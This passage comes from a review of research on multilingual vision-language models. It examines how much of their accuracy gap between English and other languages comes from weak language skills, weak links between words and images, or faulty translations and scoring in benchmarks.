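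| Encoder and languages | Before repair | After repair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-2, six well-resourced | 78.1% | 79.8% | +1.7 |
| MetaCLIP-2, five low-resource | 44.1% | 53.7% | +9.6 |
| SigLIP-2, six well-resourced | 63.3% | 68.6% | +5.3 |
| SigLIP-2, five low-resource | 21.7% | 38.8% | +17.1 |

Telugu in SigLIP-2 improved most, from 5.2% to 31.9%. A large gap remained in both encoders, but a repair with text alone improved how well captions matched pictures. Telugu words can therefore be connected to pictures by bringing them closer to words that already have the connection, as well as through captioned images in Telugu.

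The result doesn't separate the two main explanations. A dual encoder only matches text with images, so poor encoding of Swahili is hardly different from a weak link between Swahili and the images. Han and colleagues also found that languages with a smaller share of web image–text data tended to have internal states further from those for English. Scarce captions could be the cause, but these languages also tend to have poorer text data and less suitable tokenizers.

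Neither dual-encoder study shows that the same fault exists in a model that generates answers. When developers build a VLM from a dual encoder, they usually keep the vision half and discard the text half. The prompt goes instead to a language backbone trained on far more text. Han and colleagues exclude such models from their study.

### Accepting false statements in Arabic

Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, tested VLMs that write answers. Their benchmark, M²CQA, has 9,990 items with images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each item has one true statement and two false but plausible ones, in English, Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian Arabic and Levantine Arabic. For a picture of a traditional dagger, for instance, the true statement is that it is a khanjar, and one of the false statements is that it is a hunting knife. The model judges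 each statement separately as true or false.

The researchers measure how often a model that accepts the true statement also accepts at least one of the false ones. They call this the counterfactual hallucination rate:

rate = (accuracy on true statements − share of items with all three right) / accuracy on true statements

Suppose a model accepts the true statement for 900 of 1,000 images in English and rejects both false statements for 720 of those 900. It fails to reject at least one false statement for the other 180, a rate of 180/900, or 0.20. If it also accepts 900 true statements in Egyptian Arabic but rejects both false ones for only 540 of those images, the rate is 0.40. Accuracy on the true statements would be 90% in both languages, so it would not show the difference.

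The table shows four models that answered without explaining their reasoning. Fanar-Oryx and AIN had extra training in Arabic. "True" is accuracy on the true statements, and the dialect figures are averages of Egyptian and Levantine.

| Model | English, true | English, rate | Standard Arabic, true | Standard Arabic, rate | Dialects, true | Dialects, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93% | 0.10 | 88% | 0.14 | 88% | 0.17 |
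| Gemma-3-27B | 94% | 0.19 | 93% | 0.30 | 93% | 0.32 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 94% | 0.12 | 74% | 0.14 | 71% | 0.15 |
| AIN | 93% | 0.14 | 95% | 0.55 | 97% | 0.79 |

Gemma's results fit well with the view that the link between words and image fails in some languages. It accepted almost as many true statements in the Arabic dialects as in English, but it was much more likely to accept false ones in the dialects. It apparently understood the Arabic but was less able to check the details against the picture.

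However, a model that answers "true" when unsure would produce the same pattern. AIN accepted 97% of the true statements in the dialects, but also 62% of the false ones. Its rate of 0.79 is slightly worse than the 0.75 expected from tossing a coin for every statement, which would reject both false statements only a quarter of the time. AIN's high accuracy on true statements is therefore weak evidence that it recognised what was in the picture. Fanar-Oryx had the opposite bias and rejected more statements of both kinds in Arabic, which kept its rate low.

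Averaging the accuracy on true and false statements removes much of the effect of these habits, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. From English to the dialects, this average falls by 4.5 points for Qwen3-VL, 5 for Gemma, 12 for Fanar-Oryx and 24.5 for AIN. All four models are therefore worse at telling true statements from false ones in the dialects, but the loss is modest in the two general-purpose models.

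M²CQA can't show whether this loss of accuracy comes from misunderstanding the language or from failing to link its words to the image, because it has no matched text-only task. The statements for one image often differ only in a noun, so misreading that noun is enough to cause an error. The Arabic versions are also machine translations, which can easily lose the difference between two kinds of knife.

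Some of the errors arise while the model is writing. In Standard Arabic, Fanar-Oryx had an error rate of 0.11 when it answered before explaining and 0.34 when it reasoned before answering, although the image and statements were the same. In English, the rates were 0.12 and 0.13. Gemma did slightly better in Arabic when it reasoned first, so the effect does not hold for all models.

### Attention to the image in different languages

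Researchers can also test the link by looking at which parts of the image a model uses. In a language backbone, components called attention heads pass information between tokens. At each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and takes more information from those with larger weights. The weights on the image tokens form a map of the picture, and researchers can compare the maps for the same question in two languages.

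Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, compared InternVL3.5-14B's attention maps over image patches for 100 images and ten languages, including Hindi, Thai, Malay and Japanese. They took the maps at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. The average cosine similarity across the 45 pairs of languages was 0.95, where 1 means two maps have the same pattern of weights and 0 means they have no patches in common. Hindi's maps were the least similar to those of the other languages, with an average of 0.94.

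This is evidence against a simple version of the link view, in which a question in Hindi makes the model attend to the wrong part of the picture. But the test was limited. The images come from a benchmark that asks for descriptions, which give the model little reason to concentrate on one object in any language. The ten languages did not include English or any language as low-resource as Basque or Luxembourgish. Zheng and colleagues also averaged the maps over all the heads in a layer, which can hide differences between individual heads.

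In *CLAIM*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found a different result with an older model, LLaVA-1.5. They asked it whether particular objects were in a picture and measured how much of its attention to the image fell on the object in question. The language of the question made almost no difference in the early layers, but in the middle layers, attention to the object was up to about 32% lower for non-English questions than for English ones.

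The two results do not contradict each other, because they involve different models, questions and comparisons. LLaVA-1.5 learned to use images almost entirely from English, and answering a question about one object requires more precise attention than writing a description.

To try to correct the problem, Ye and colleagues recorded the output of selected attention heads for 1,000 images after the question "What is it in the image?" in English and in another language, and averaged the difference. Adding this average difference while the model answered questions in Spanish raised its accuracy on one set from 63.0% to 87.3%, close to its English accuracy of 88.5%.

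Such a large gain without new training shows that the model already had most of what it needed to answer in Spanish, but not that the missing part was a link between Spanish words and images. A correction calculated from Chinese and English alone raised the Spanish score almost as much, to 86.7%, so very little of the benefit was specific to Spanish. The correction may have made the model process any question more like an English one, which could improve its understanding of the question as well as its use of the picture.

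When Zheng and colleagues applied the CLAIM correction to InternVL3.5-14B, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell by about 5%, with a 95% interval that included zero. They argue that in this model the differences between languages develop as the answer gets longer. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so a small difference at the start can grow.

To test this, Zheng and colleagues compared descriptions that the model wrote freely with runs in which it had to follow translations of one fixed description. In all ten languages, the distance between the model's internal states and those in English grew more when it wrote freely. They then slightly weakened, at every word, the part of the internal state that the languages did not share. Invented objects fell from 4.5% to 3.9% of those mentioned, a relative reduction of almost 14%, while changes of the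 same size in random directions had little effect.

This drift may explain part of the gap in long descriptions, but it can explain little of the gap on a multiple-choice test where the model answers with a single letter, because differences have almost no text in which to build up.

### Attending to the right place and answering wrongly

A model could attend to an image similarly in two languages and still use it less well in one of them. Attention weights show where information comes from, but later layers must combine that information with the question to produce an answer, and they can fail even when the attention weights are right.

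Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found such failures in four families of VLMs. They used questions for which people had marked the part of the image that contains the answer. In the deeper layers, the models attended far more to the marked part than to the rest of the image, even on questions they got wrong. Highlighting the attended region and asking again raised accuracy, so the models had been locating useful information without fully using it.

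A model can attend to the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) added a fifth ring to the Audi logo and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to count the rings. The model attended strongly to all five but answered "4", the number in the real logo. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 errors by LLaVA-1.5 on questions about whether an object was present. In about 15% of them, the model concentrated its attention on the object, such as a chair, but answered that it was absent.

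These studies cover wrong answers in general, not the effect of prompt language. If the failure they describe were more common in Hindi than in English, the attention maps for the two languages could be almost identical while accuracy differed widely.

### A concept first, then a word

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, tested what individual attention heads contribute and did not rely on attention maps alone. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on two inputs, copied the output of chosen heads from the first run into the second and checked how the answer changed. If the second run gives the first run's answer, those heads must have carried the information that determines it.

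Most of their experiments used a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The model answered these questions in stages. At the word "star", a group of 16 heads matched the word to the panel containing a star. Other heads passed that panel's location to the point where the answer begins. A third group, which the researchers call gaze heads, then read the letter from the panel.

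When the question "What shape is the green marker?" was asked in English, German, French and Chinese, the gaze heads produced nearly the same output for one image in two languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. For two images in one language, the similarity was only 0.50. The second figure provides a baseline that the attention result lacks, since it shows how far similarity falls when the content differs.

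The researchers then copied the gaze heads' output from a run with a different image and a different language. In 82% of cases, the model named the shape from the other image, always in the language of its own question. In 95% of cases, copying the output of a separate group of 16 heads changed the language of the answer but not the shape. The model apparently retrieves a concept largely independent of the prompt language, then turns it into a word.

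The concept is not entirely language-neutral, however. When the researchers converted the gaze heads' output into its nearest words, the top ones were always English or Chinese, even when the question was in German or French. English and Chinese are also the two main languages of the captions in Qwen3-VL's training data.

If the same stages operate in other languages, the link could fail at two points. The model might retrieve the right concept but lack the word for it, which matters little when the answer is the letter of an option. Or it might fail earlier, by not matching the word in the question to the right part of the image. Because the image comes before the question in these experiments, only the signal from the word can vary. For the match to work, a Telugu word for "star" would have to produce a signal close to that of the English word.

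The link view predicts that second failure, but the experiments can't confirm that it occurs, because the model named the shape correctly every time in all four languages. The results describe a working link and don't show which stage fails in a language such as Telugu or Azerbaijani.

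## The view that the tests produce part of the gap

A model can score lower in another language because of a fault in the test. The translation may ask a different question, or the scoring program may fail to recognise a correct answer. The picture may contain English words that match only the English version of the question. Such faults usually favour English, because researchers wrote most of these tests in English and developed the scoring with English answers in mind. On this view, the tests produce much of the measured gap, and the strongest models may have almost no gap.

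### A gap that nearly disappeared

The best evidence for this view comes from a text-only test. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points, although French text is plentiful online.

The scoring program parsed all numbers in English format. In French, a dot can separate thousands, so the program read "2.000" as 2. When the program parsed French numbers correctly, GPT-5's score rose to 90.0%. Most of the remaining errors came from the translations, even though professionals had produced them. In one German version, the question is how many girls are in the girl scouts, while in the English it is how many are not. Another turns "5 less" into "5 times less". With the translations corrected too, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in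 English, a difference of three problems.

The table, calculated from Peter and colleagues' scores, shows how the corrections changed the gap between English and the average of the other ten languages.

| Model | Gap before corrections | Gap after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 10.6 | 6.8 |

A good part of the gap remained for the two smaller models. GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English.

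The correction method may also have made the gaps too small. Peter and colleagues retranslated a problem whenever most of the strong models failed it, then checked that models could solve the new version. This finds real errors, but it would also replace a correct translation if most of those models failed the problem. When scores are close to 100% in every language, a gap also has little room to show.

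### Errors in the translations

A translation error can change the correct answer to a question or leave the question with no correct answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives examples from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. In the Slovenian translation, two different options became identical. In the French one, a boy who had developed breasts became a female patient, which changes the diagnosis. Errors can also raise scores. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) points out that when a translator translates the question and the options separately, grammatical gender can give away the correct option.

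The Indian audit used machine translation throughout. Swastik R first checked the translations by having a second system, Gemini 2.0 Flash, translate 50 questions per language and measuring how many distinct characters the two versions shared. This was a weak check. One Telugu translation dropped the question and ended in 139 dollar signs, yet it scored 0.78, above the pass mark of 0.65.

A program then compared all 980 questions with their translations and flagged about 24% in each language for problems such as missing numbers, lost symbols or damaged answer options. A fault in the translation software had split the word "Yes" in all 77 yes-or-no questions. In Hindi, it became "ye s" or "aap s" ("aap" means "you").

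The program could not judge meaning, so a language model reviewed the 300 samples from the first check. It found a major error of meaning or an omission in 57 of them (19%; 95% interval 15% to 24%). For example, "What is the mean of the numbers?" became a question about their meaning, and several translations left out the final sentence, which was often the question. Native speakers have not yet confirmed these judgements, and the review did not cover the answer options.

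If translation errors were the main cause of the gap, the gap should be largest where the errors are most common. The table compares the error rate and the gap for each of the audit's three sources of questions.

| Source | Samples with a major error or omission | Average gap, eight models | Gap, Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4.9% | 20.6 | 21.5 |
| MathVista | 22.6% | 16.8 | 29.3 |
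| MMMU | 46.7% | 11.9 | 22.8 |

The average gap is smallest on MMMU, which has by far the worst translations, and largest on ScienceQA, which has the best. MMMU's college-level questions are hard in English too, so models have less accuracy to lose there. Even so, translation errors can't be the main reason for the large gaps on ScienceQA.

Translation errors could matter more in models with small gaps. If every major error turned a right answer into a wrong one, a model would lose about 19% of its correct English answers. That would be 12 points for Qwen3-VL-30B, about half of its 24.9-point gap. It would be 10 points for GPT-4o and Gemma 3-27B, almost all of GPT-4o's gap of 11.3 and all of Gemma's 9.8. The true losses should be smaller, since a model may guess correctly or work out what the question meant. Most models solved one MGSM problem correctly even though its German version had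 "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday".

Translation quality explains less well why models did worse in the Dravidian languages than in the Indo-Aryan ones. The program flagged nearly the same share of questions in all six languages. The language model found major errors or omissions in 30% of the Kannada samples and 12% of the Hindi ones, but with 50 samples per language, that difference could be due to chance.

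### Three ways to score an unreadable answer

Unreadable answers can also widen the gap. For Aya-Vision-8B, they rose from 9.1% of responses in English to 54.3% in the Dravidian languages. Besides counting them as wrong, a researcher can leave them out or credit them at the rate expected from guessing. All three rules fit one formula:

score = r + f × p

Here r is the share of all questions with a readable, correct answer, f is the share with an unreadable answer, and p is the credit each unreadable answer receives. Counting unreadable answers as wrong sets p to 0. Giving them the credit expected from guessing sets p to 0.25 on a four-option test. Leaving them out has the same effect as setting p to the model's accuracy on its readable answers, r / (1 − f).

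Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions in English and gets 60 right and 36 wrong, with 4 unreadable. In language A it gets 33 right and 27 wrong, with 40 unreadable.

| Unreadable answers (invented data) | English | Language A | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 60% | 33% | 27 |
| Credited at chance | 61% | 43% | 18 |
| Left out | 62.5% | 55% | 7.5 |

The same responses give a gap of 27 points or 7.5, depending on how one treats the unreadable answers. Counting them as wrong assumes that the model could not answer any of those questions correctly. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, which overestimates its accuracy if it tends to ramble when it can't answer correctly.

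The rule for scoring unreadable answers greatly affected the audit's comparison of language families. Aya-Vision-8B's extra loss in the Dravidian languages shrank from 13.2 points to 4.5 when unreadable answers were left out, and to 4.1 when they were credited at chance. It would disappear if about 41% of the unreadable answers were correct. Only about 30% of Aya's readable answers in those languages were correct, so some difference between the families probably remains. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the difference was only 2.4 points to begin with, and it reversed when unreadable answers were left out.

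The gap between English and the Indian languages is more robust. The next table shows this gap under each rule, recalculated from Swastik R's accuracies and failure rates, rounded to whole points.

| Model | Counted as wrong | Credited at chance | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 25 | 22 | 21 |
| Aya-Vision-8B | 22 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 17 | 17 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 20 | 17 | 20 |
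| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 10 | 10 | 11 |

When unreadable answers are left out, every model still has a gap of at least 10 points. Aya's gap shrinks most, by about 8 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's gap widens, because the model often failed to give a clear answer in English too. Scoring faults can therefore also hide a gap. In English, the model scored 63.9% on multiple-choice questions but only 2.8% on questions that asked for a number, where it wrote long explanations without a clear final figure.

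The MathVista scoring fault inflated the gaps of five models, and none of these rules corrects it. For 114 questions, the answer key held the text of the correct option instead of its letter, and translation altered that text, for example from "6cm" to "6 cm". The scoring program could then credit only 24 or 25 of the 114 in each Indian language. This accounts for at least 5.7 points of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's gap.

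Scoring errors could even make a model score lower with real images than with blank ones. Suppose a model replies to blank images with a single letter and gets 30% right. With real images it gets 42% right but answers in full Tamil sentences, a third of which the scoring program can't read and counts as wrong. If the unreadable answers are right as often as the others, its score is 28%. The real images would appear to lower accuracy although they raised it by 12 points.

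### Asking the model to think step by step

Changing the prompt can affect unreadable answers differently in different languages. Swastik R replaced the usual answer instruction for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with one that began "Think step by step", translated into each language. The last column of the table is calculated from the accuracies and failure rates.

| Prompt language | Change in accuracy | Change in unreadable answers | Change in accuracy, readable answers only |
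|---|---|---|---|
| English | −1.8 | −6.1 | −5.2 |
| Hindi | −9.2 | +13.0 | −5.5 |
| Bengali | −14.4 | +13.4 | −13.4 |
| Marathi | +3.3 | −3.7 | +2.3 |
| Tamil | +1.0 | −5.8 | −1.4 |
| Telugu | −4.1 | +1.7 | −4.9 |
| Kannada | −11.4 | +17.0 | −7.7 |

Accuracy fell most in the three languages where unreadable answers increased most, and it rose in Marathi and Tamil, where unreadable answers became less common. Among readable answers, accuracy fell about as much in Hindi as in English, so the apparent difference between those two languages came from the form of the replies. In the first version of the audit, the losses were interpreted as a sign that the model's reasoning works only in English.

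The Bengali result is harder to explain as a scoring effect. Unreadable answers rose by 13.4 points, nearly matching the 14.4-point fall in accuracy, but accuracy among the readable answers fell by almost as much as overall accuracy. The instruction probably made the Bengali answers worse, unless most of the replies that became unreadable were correct.

### English words in the pictures

English words appeared in 43.2% of the audit's images and could widen or narrow the gap. Translation also created a mismatch in geometry questions, where the Hindi text often spelled out the names of points in Hindi letters. The line KL, for example, became "ke. el.", while the figure still showed K and L.

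Translating the labels too is one way to find out which effect is larger. Onohara, Miyai and colleagues (2024) did this for 360 questions in *JMMMU*, a Japanese version of MMMU. They tested models on each question in English, with only the question in Japanese, and with both the question and the words in the image in Japanese. Across the eight models whose scores they highlight, translating the question lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, and translating the image as well brought the loss to about 3 points.

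Translating the English labels did not consistently narrow the gap. Six of the eight models lost a little more accuracy, and two regained some. No model's accuracy changed by more than about 3 points, which could be chance with 360 questions. English labels are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap in the Indian audit, although results for Japanese may not apply to Kannada.

### Language and culture

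Some tests avoid translation by using new questions for each language, often about local food, art or history. A low score can then mean that the model doesn't know the culture, even if it reads the language well.

JMMMU has two sets of questions in Japanese: 720 translated from English, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and 600 new ones on Japanese art, heritage and history and on world history as taught in Japan. GPT-4o scored 51.8% on the translated questions and 66.7% on the new ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.6% and 51.0%. A general weakness in Japanese can't easily explain why Claude scored much lower than GPT-4o only on the new questions. When Onohara and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors on the new questions by hand, 53.8% came from missing knowledge and only 4.8% from misunderstanding the text.

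The translated questions also help test whether the other faults explain the gap. Subject experts fluent in Japanese corrected the translations, and the scoring program replaced unreadable answers with a random choice. Accuracy was still lower in Japanese than in English, by 4.3 points on average and by up to 8.6.

GPT-4o's gap was only 0.3 points, but it answered 28.6% of the questions correctly in only one of the two languages. In about 70% of the cases where it was right only in Japanese, it had written out its reasoning before answering, contrary to the instruction. This seems to have raised its Japanese score.

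Onohara and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without the images. It scored 44.9% in English and 40.3% in Japanese, so the images added 7.2 points in English and 11.5 in Japanese. This is the opposite of the pattern in the Indian audit, though the extra reasoning in Japanese may have contributed.

### The same questions as text and as pictures

PM⁴Bench gives every language the same content, so differences in cultural knowledge can't be mistaken for differences in language ability. Gao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, translated 1,730 college-level questions from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, into nine languages. Two groups of native speakers each wrote a translation, and an AI model chose the best from these and a machine translation, selecting a human version more than 99% of the time.

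Each question comes in two formats. In one, the model receives the text and the picture separately, as in most tests. In the other, it receives a single image containing the whole question, like a screenshot. The table, calculated from Gao and colleagues' scores, shows how far the average score for the other nine languages fell below the English score in each format.

| Model | English, separate text | Gap, separate text | English, text in image | Gap, text in image |
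|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 1.4 | 80.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.3% | 1.5 | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.1% | 2.3 | 66.9% | 7.2 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 60.9% | 3.7 | 55.4% | 7.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 59.7% | 5.2 | 61.8% | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 1.7 | 44.2% | 10.4 |

The gaps are small when the text is given separately. Llama-4-Maverick's gap is 3.7 points, compared with 14.9 in the Indian audit. Better translations may be part of the reason, but the tests also cover different languages. PM⁴Bench covers Chinese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Russian, Hungarian, Serbian, Czech and Arabic, most of which have far more text online than Kannada or Telugu.

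Putting the text in the image widened the gap for all six models, because they had to recognise the letters before they could understand the question. Accuracy fell most in Thai and Arabic. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 64.4% in Thai with separate text and 47.4% with the text in the image, while its English score hardly changed.

When Gao and colleagues supplied the text alongside the image, scores rose and varied less between languages. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the standard deviation across languages fell from about 22% of the average score to about 4%, so most of the variation had come from reading the text in the image.

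Some tests, including the Kangaroo mathematics problems and the charts in MInfoVisQA, use pictures whose words have been translated. Part of the gap in those tests may reflect difficulty reading a script, which is a visual skill, even in a model that understands the language well when given text.

### The gap that remains

In the Indian audit, ScienceQA is the best benchmark for judging how much of the gap remains after accounting for test errors. Its answer key uses letters, so the MathVista scoring fault doesn't affect it, and only about 5% of its sampled questions had major translation errors. Those errors could lower a model's score by at most about 5 points, or 10 at the upper end of the sample's 95% interval. Qwen3-VL-30B lost 21.5 points on ScienceQA and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 24.8. Unreadable answers and damage to the translated options, which the review did not check, could each account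 for a few more points. Even with generous allowances for all of these, a substantial gap probably remains in both models.

Large gaps can remain even after careful translation. Native speakers corrected the captions in MultiInpaintCOCO, but Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 21.9 points lower in Azerbaijani than in English.

For the strongest models in well-resourced languages, faults in the test could produce the whole gap. GPT-5's gaps on PM⁴Bench range from 0.5 to 2.5 points with separate text, and most are small enough to be chance when each language is taken alone. All nine favour English, so a small real difference is likely, but faulty translations of one or two questions in a hundred would be enough to produce it. GPT-4o and Gemma 3-27B fall in between. On ScienceQA, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points, and faults in the test could explain most of that loss. Gemma gained 2.7 points, so it has no loss to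 explain.

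## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Many smaller models still show a substantial accuracy gap between languages after researchers correct the tests. On an ordinary benchmark, a weak command of the language and a weak link between its words and the image would both produce this gap. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change something else, such as the images, the language of the question or the model's training, so that the two explanations predict different results.

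### Fact-checking without the images

If a model is weak in the prompt's language, it should also lose accuracy on a task without images. If its only weakness is in connecting that language to images, the loss should not appear on such a task. Faulty translations lower accuracy with or without images, so any gap that remains on the text-only task could still come from errors in the test.

*ORBIT* (Trieu, Nguyen-Tran and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on fact-checking. The model receives a claim with text and image evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The researchers machine-translated the claims and text evidence from English into Spanish, Russian, Vietnamese, Japanese, Javanese, Welsh, Māori and Tigrinya, but kept the instructions in English. The three labels are about equally common, so guessing scores about 33%.

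With the images present, Qwen3-VL-4B was right 55.0% of the time when the claim and evidence were both in English. Translating only the evidence lowered this to 47.7% for Javanese and 37.0% for Tigrinya. Translating only the claim lowered it almost as much, to 48.3% and 40.1%, although Trieu and colleagues describe the language of the evidence as the main cause of the losses.

They then removed the images for six language combinations, such as a Welsh claim with Russian evidence, each including at least one low-resource language.

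| Model | English, no images | Six combinations, no images | Loss | Six combinations, with images | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54.3% | 36.2% | 18.1 | 41.7% | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.4% | 33.8% | 11.7 | 34.4% | 0.7 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | 42.5% | 28.1% | 14.4 | 30.9% | 2.8 |

All three models lost a lot of accuracy when given only text, so a weak link to the image can't be the whole explanation. Gemma and LFM2-VL fell to chance or below, so their losses could hardly have been larger.

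Trieu and colleagues conclude that the models fail both at understanding the text and at connecting it to the images. The test supports the first claim much better than the second. Evidence of a weaker connection would be that images raise scores less in the other languages than in English, but the paper has no English score with images for these questions. Qwen3-VL scored 54.3% in English on these questions without images, and a similar 55.0% on a different set with images. Images may therefore add little in English too, in which case this task is poorly suited to detecting a weaker connection in other languages.

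In two of the six combinations, Gemma scored 0.2 and 0.5 points lower with the images than without them. These are differences of two and about five questions out of 1,118, so they could easily be chance. The control also used no image rather than a blank one, so these results don't show that Gemma did worse than it would have with a blank image.

Translation errors may account for part of the losses. Two language models scored the translations, and Trieu and colleagues take the scores as evidence that the main facts survived. They also point out that Qwen3-VL lost more on Welsh claims with Russian evidence (15.8 points) than on English claims with Welsh evidence (12.6 points), although the translations in the first combination scored higher. That comparison is weak because the first combination has two translated texts and the second has only one.

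### Translating the question back into English

Another approach is to translate the question into English and leave the image unchanged. With a perfect translation, the model would be answering the English question, so its score would return to the English level whether it had failed to understand the original language or had understood the words without connecting them to the picture. The experiment therefore can't tell these two explanations apart. A restored score would count somewhat against a faulty test, because translating a question back into English can't restore a detail that the first translation lost.

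Having the model do the translating is more informative. A model that translates a question correctly must have understood it, so if it answers correctly only after translating, it has trouble connecting the original words to the picture or reasoning in the original language.

An early test used MaRVL, in which native speakers of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Chinese wrote statements about pairs of pictures. The model decides whether each statement is true, so guessing scores 50%. Song, Khanuja and Neubig (2025), in *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It*, translated the statements into English with Google Translate. The table shows averages over the five languages. CCLM-4M is a small model that had further training on English examples of the same task.

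| Model | Original statements | English translations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82.1% | 76.1% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.0% | 70.2% | −1.8 |
| Qwen-VL | 53.9% | 58.9% | +5.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 52.9% | 54.5% | +1.6 |
| CCLM-4M | 66.1% | 72.1% | +6.0 |

Translation into English helped the weaker models and harmed the two strongest. One Chinese statement described apples using a word that means green with a hint of cyan, which Google Translate rendered as "turquoise". GPT-4V judged the statement correctly in Chinese but not in English. For a model that handles the original language well, such errors can outweigh any benefit of English.

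Song and colleagues also replaced the pictures with captions and had a text-only language model judge the statements. With captions written by LLaVA-1.6-34B, accuracy in the five languages rose from 52.9% to 75.5%. Accuracy on a similar English test rose about as much, from 54.9% to 77.8%, so the captions evidently removed a difficulty that has little to do with language, perhaps comparing two pictures at once.

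In 2026, Trieu and colleagues tried both methods on their fact-checking task. Either a small translation model, NLLB-200, translated the claims and evidence into English, or the VLM translated them itself before answering. With evidence in the four low-resource languages, the separate translator raised accuracy by 0.7 points for Qwen3-VL, 1.2 for Gemma and 2.7 for LFM2-VL. Self-translation raised it by 0.8, 0.3 and 2.5 points, respectively.

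These gains are small compared with the losses. When the claim was in English and the evidence in Tigrinya, the separate translator raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 37.0% to 41.5%. Accuracy with the original English evidence was 55.0%, so the translator recovered only 4.6 of the 18 points lost. Self-translation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, most likely because Qwen3-VL can't read Tigrinya well enough to translate it. This supports the view that the model is weak in the language. But the passages were long, and a model of this size may also make mistakes when translating long texts from languages it knows.

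The translation test on the Kangaroo mathematics problems, also from 2026, was much more successful. This may be because the problems are short and the model saw the original as well as the translation.

### Training on text alone

If the backbone is weak in a language, training it on more text in that language should improve the model's answers about images, and so should starting with a backbone that already knows the language well. If the link between images and the language is weak, training on text should help less than training on captioned images, though it could still help by making the model's representations of words in that language more similar to those of English words.

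Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, tested both predictions for Basque, which has about a thousandth as much text on the web as English. They built VLMs on two backbones, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Latxa, which is the same model trained further in Basque. They first trained only the connector, on 2.8 million captions, 80% of them in Basque. Then they trained the connector and backbone together on about 146,000 questions and answers about images. They did this four times for each backbone, using the same examples each time but with 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of them in Basque and the rest in English.

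On VQAv2, a set of questions with short answers, raising the share of Basque examples from 20% to 100% improved accuracy in Basque by only 3 points for Llama and 2 for Latxa. With no English examples, accuracy in English fell sharply.

Arana and colleagues then added about 29,000 text-only instructions and answers to the training data, 80% of them in Basque. The Llama model trained on image questions only in English benefited most, and its accuracy on the Basque version of VQAv2 improved considerably. The researchers suggest that training on Basque text can help a model use in Basque what it learned about images in English.

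The result may simply reflect the language of the model's replies. The scoring counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted Basque word. A model trained only on English questions about images might well reply in English, as Salamandra did after its English-only visual training, and a correct English answer would count as wrong. Some Basque text could correct the language of the replies without improving the model's understanding of the questions. The model had also already seen Basque with images, because its connector had learned from Basque captions.

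The choice of backbone made little difference. Four Basque speakers compared the best Latxa and Llama versions on 199 open-ended questions about images. They preferred Latxa's answer 23% of the time and Llama's 20%, and judged the two equal 54% of the time. If weak Basque were the main obstacle, Latxa should have done clearly better. The earlier backbone swap in LLaVA also had no measurable effect on accuracy.

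But both models had trained on a large amount of Basque with images before the comparison, and that training may have taught Llama most of the Basque it needed. Visual training also weakened Latxa's command of Basque. On a text-only quiz about Basque culture, Latxa did considerably worse after the training than before, even with the added text. Latxa may therefore have lost much of its advantage before the two models were compared.

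### Training on images and text together

Training on captioned images in a language teaches a model both the language and what its words refer to. If the model's main weakness is connecting words to images, captioned images should help more than the same captions alone. A study that trains only on captioned images can show that the accuracy gap can be closed, but not whether learning the language or learning what its words refer to closed it.

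One such benchmark is *PaMuk-Bench*, for which Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) translated 10,200 English image descriptions into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. People wrote or checked roughly 49,500 of the 61,200 translations. For the rest, several machine translations matched exactly. The benchmark covers finding, captioning and generating images, but not answering questions about them.

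In the search task, a model ranks photographs by how well they match a description. The table shows the average share of relevant photographs that appeared in the top ten. The extra training changed only the part of the model that processes text.

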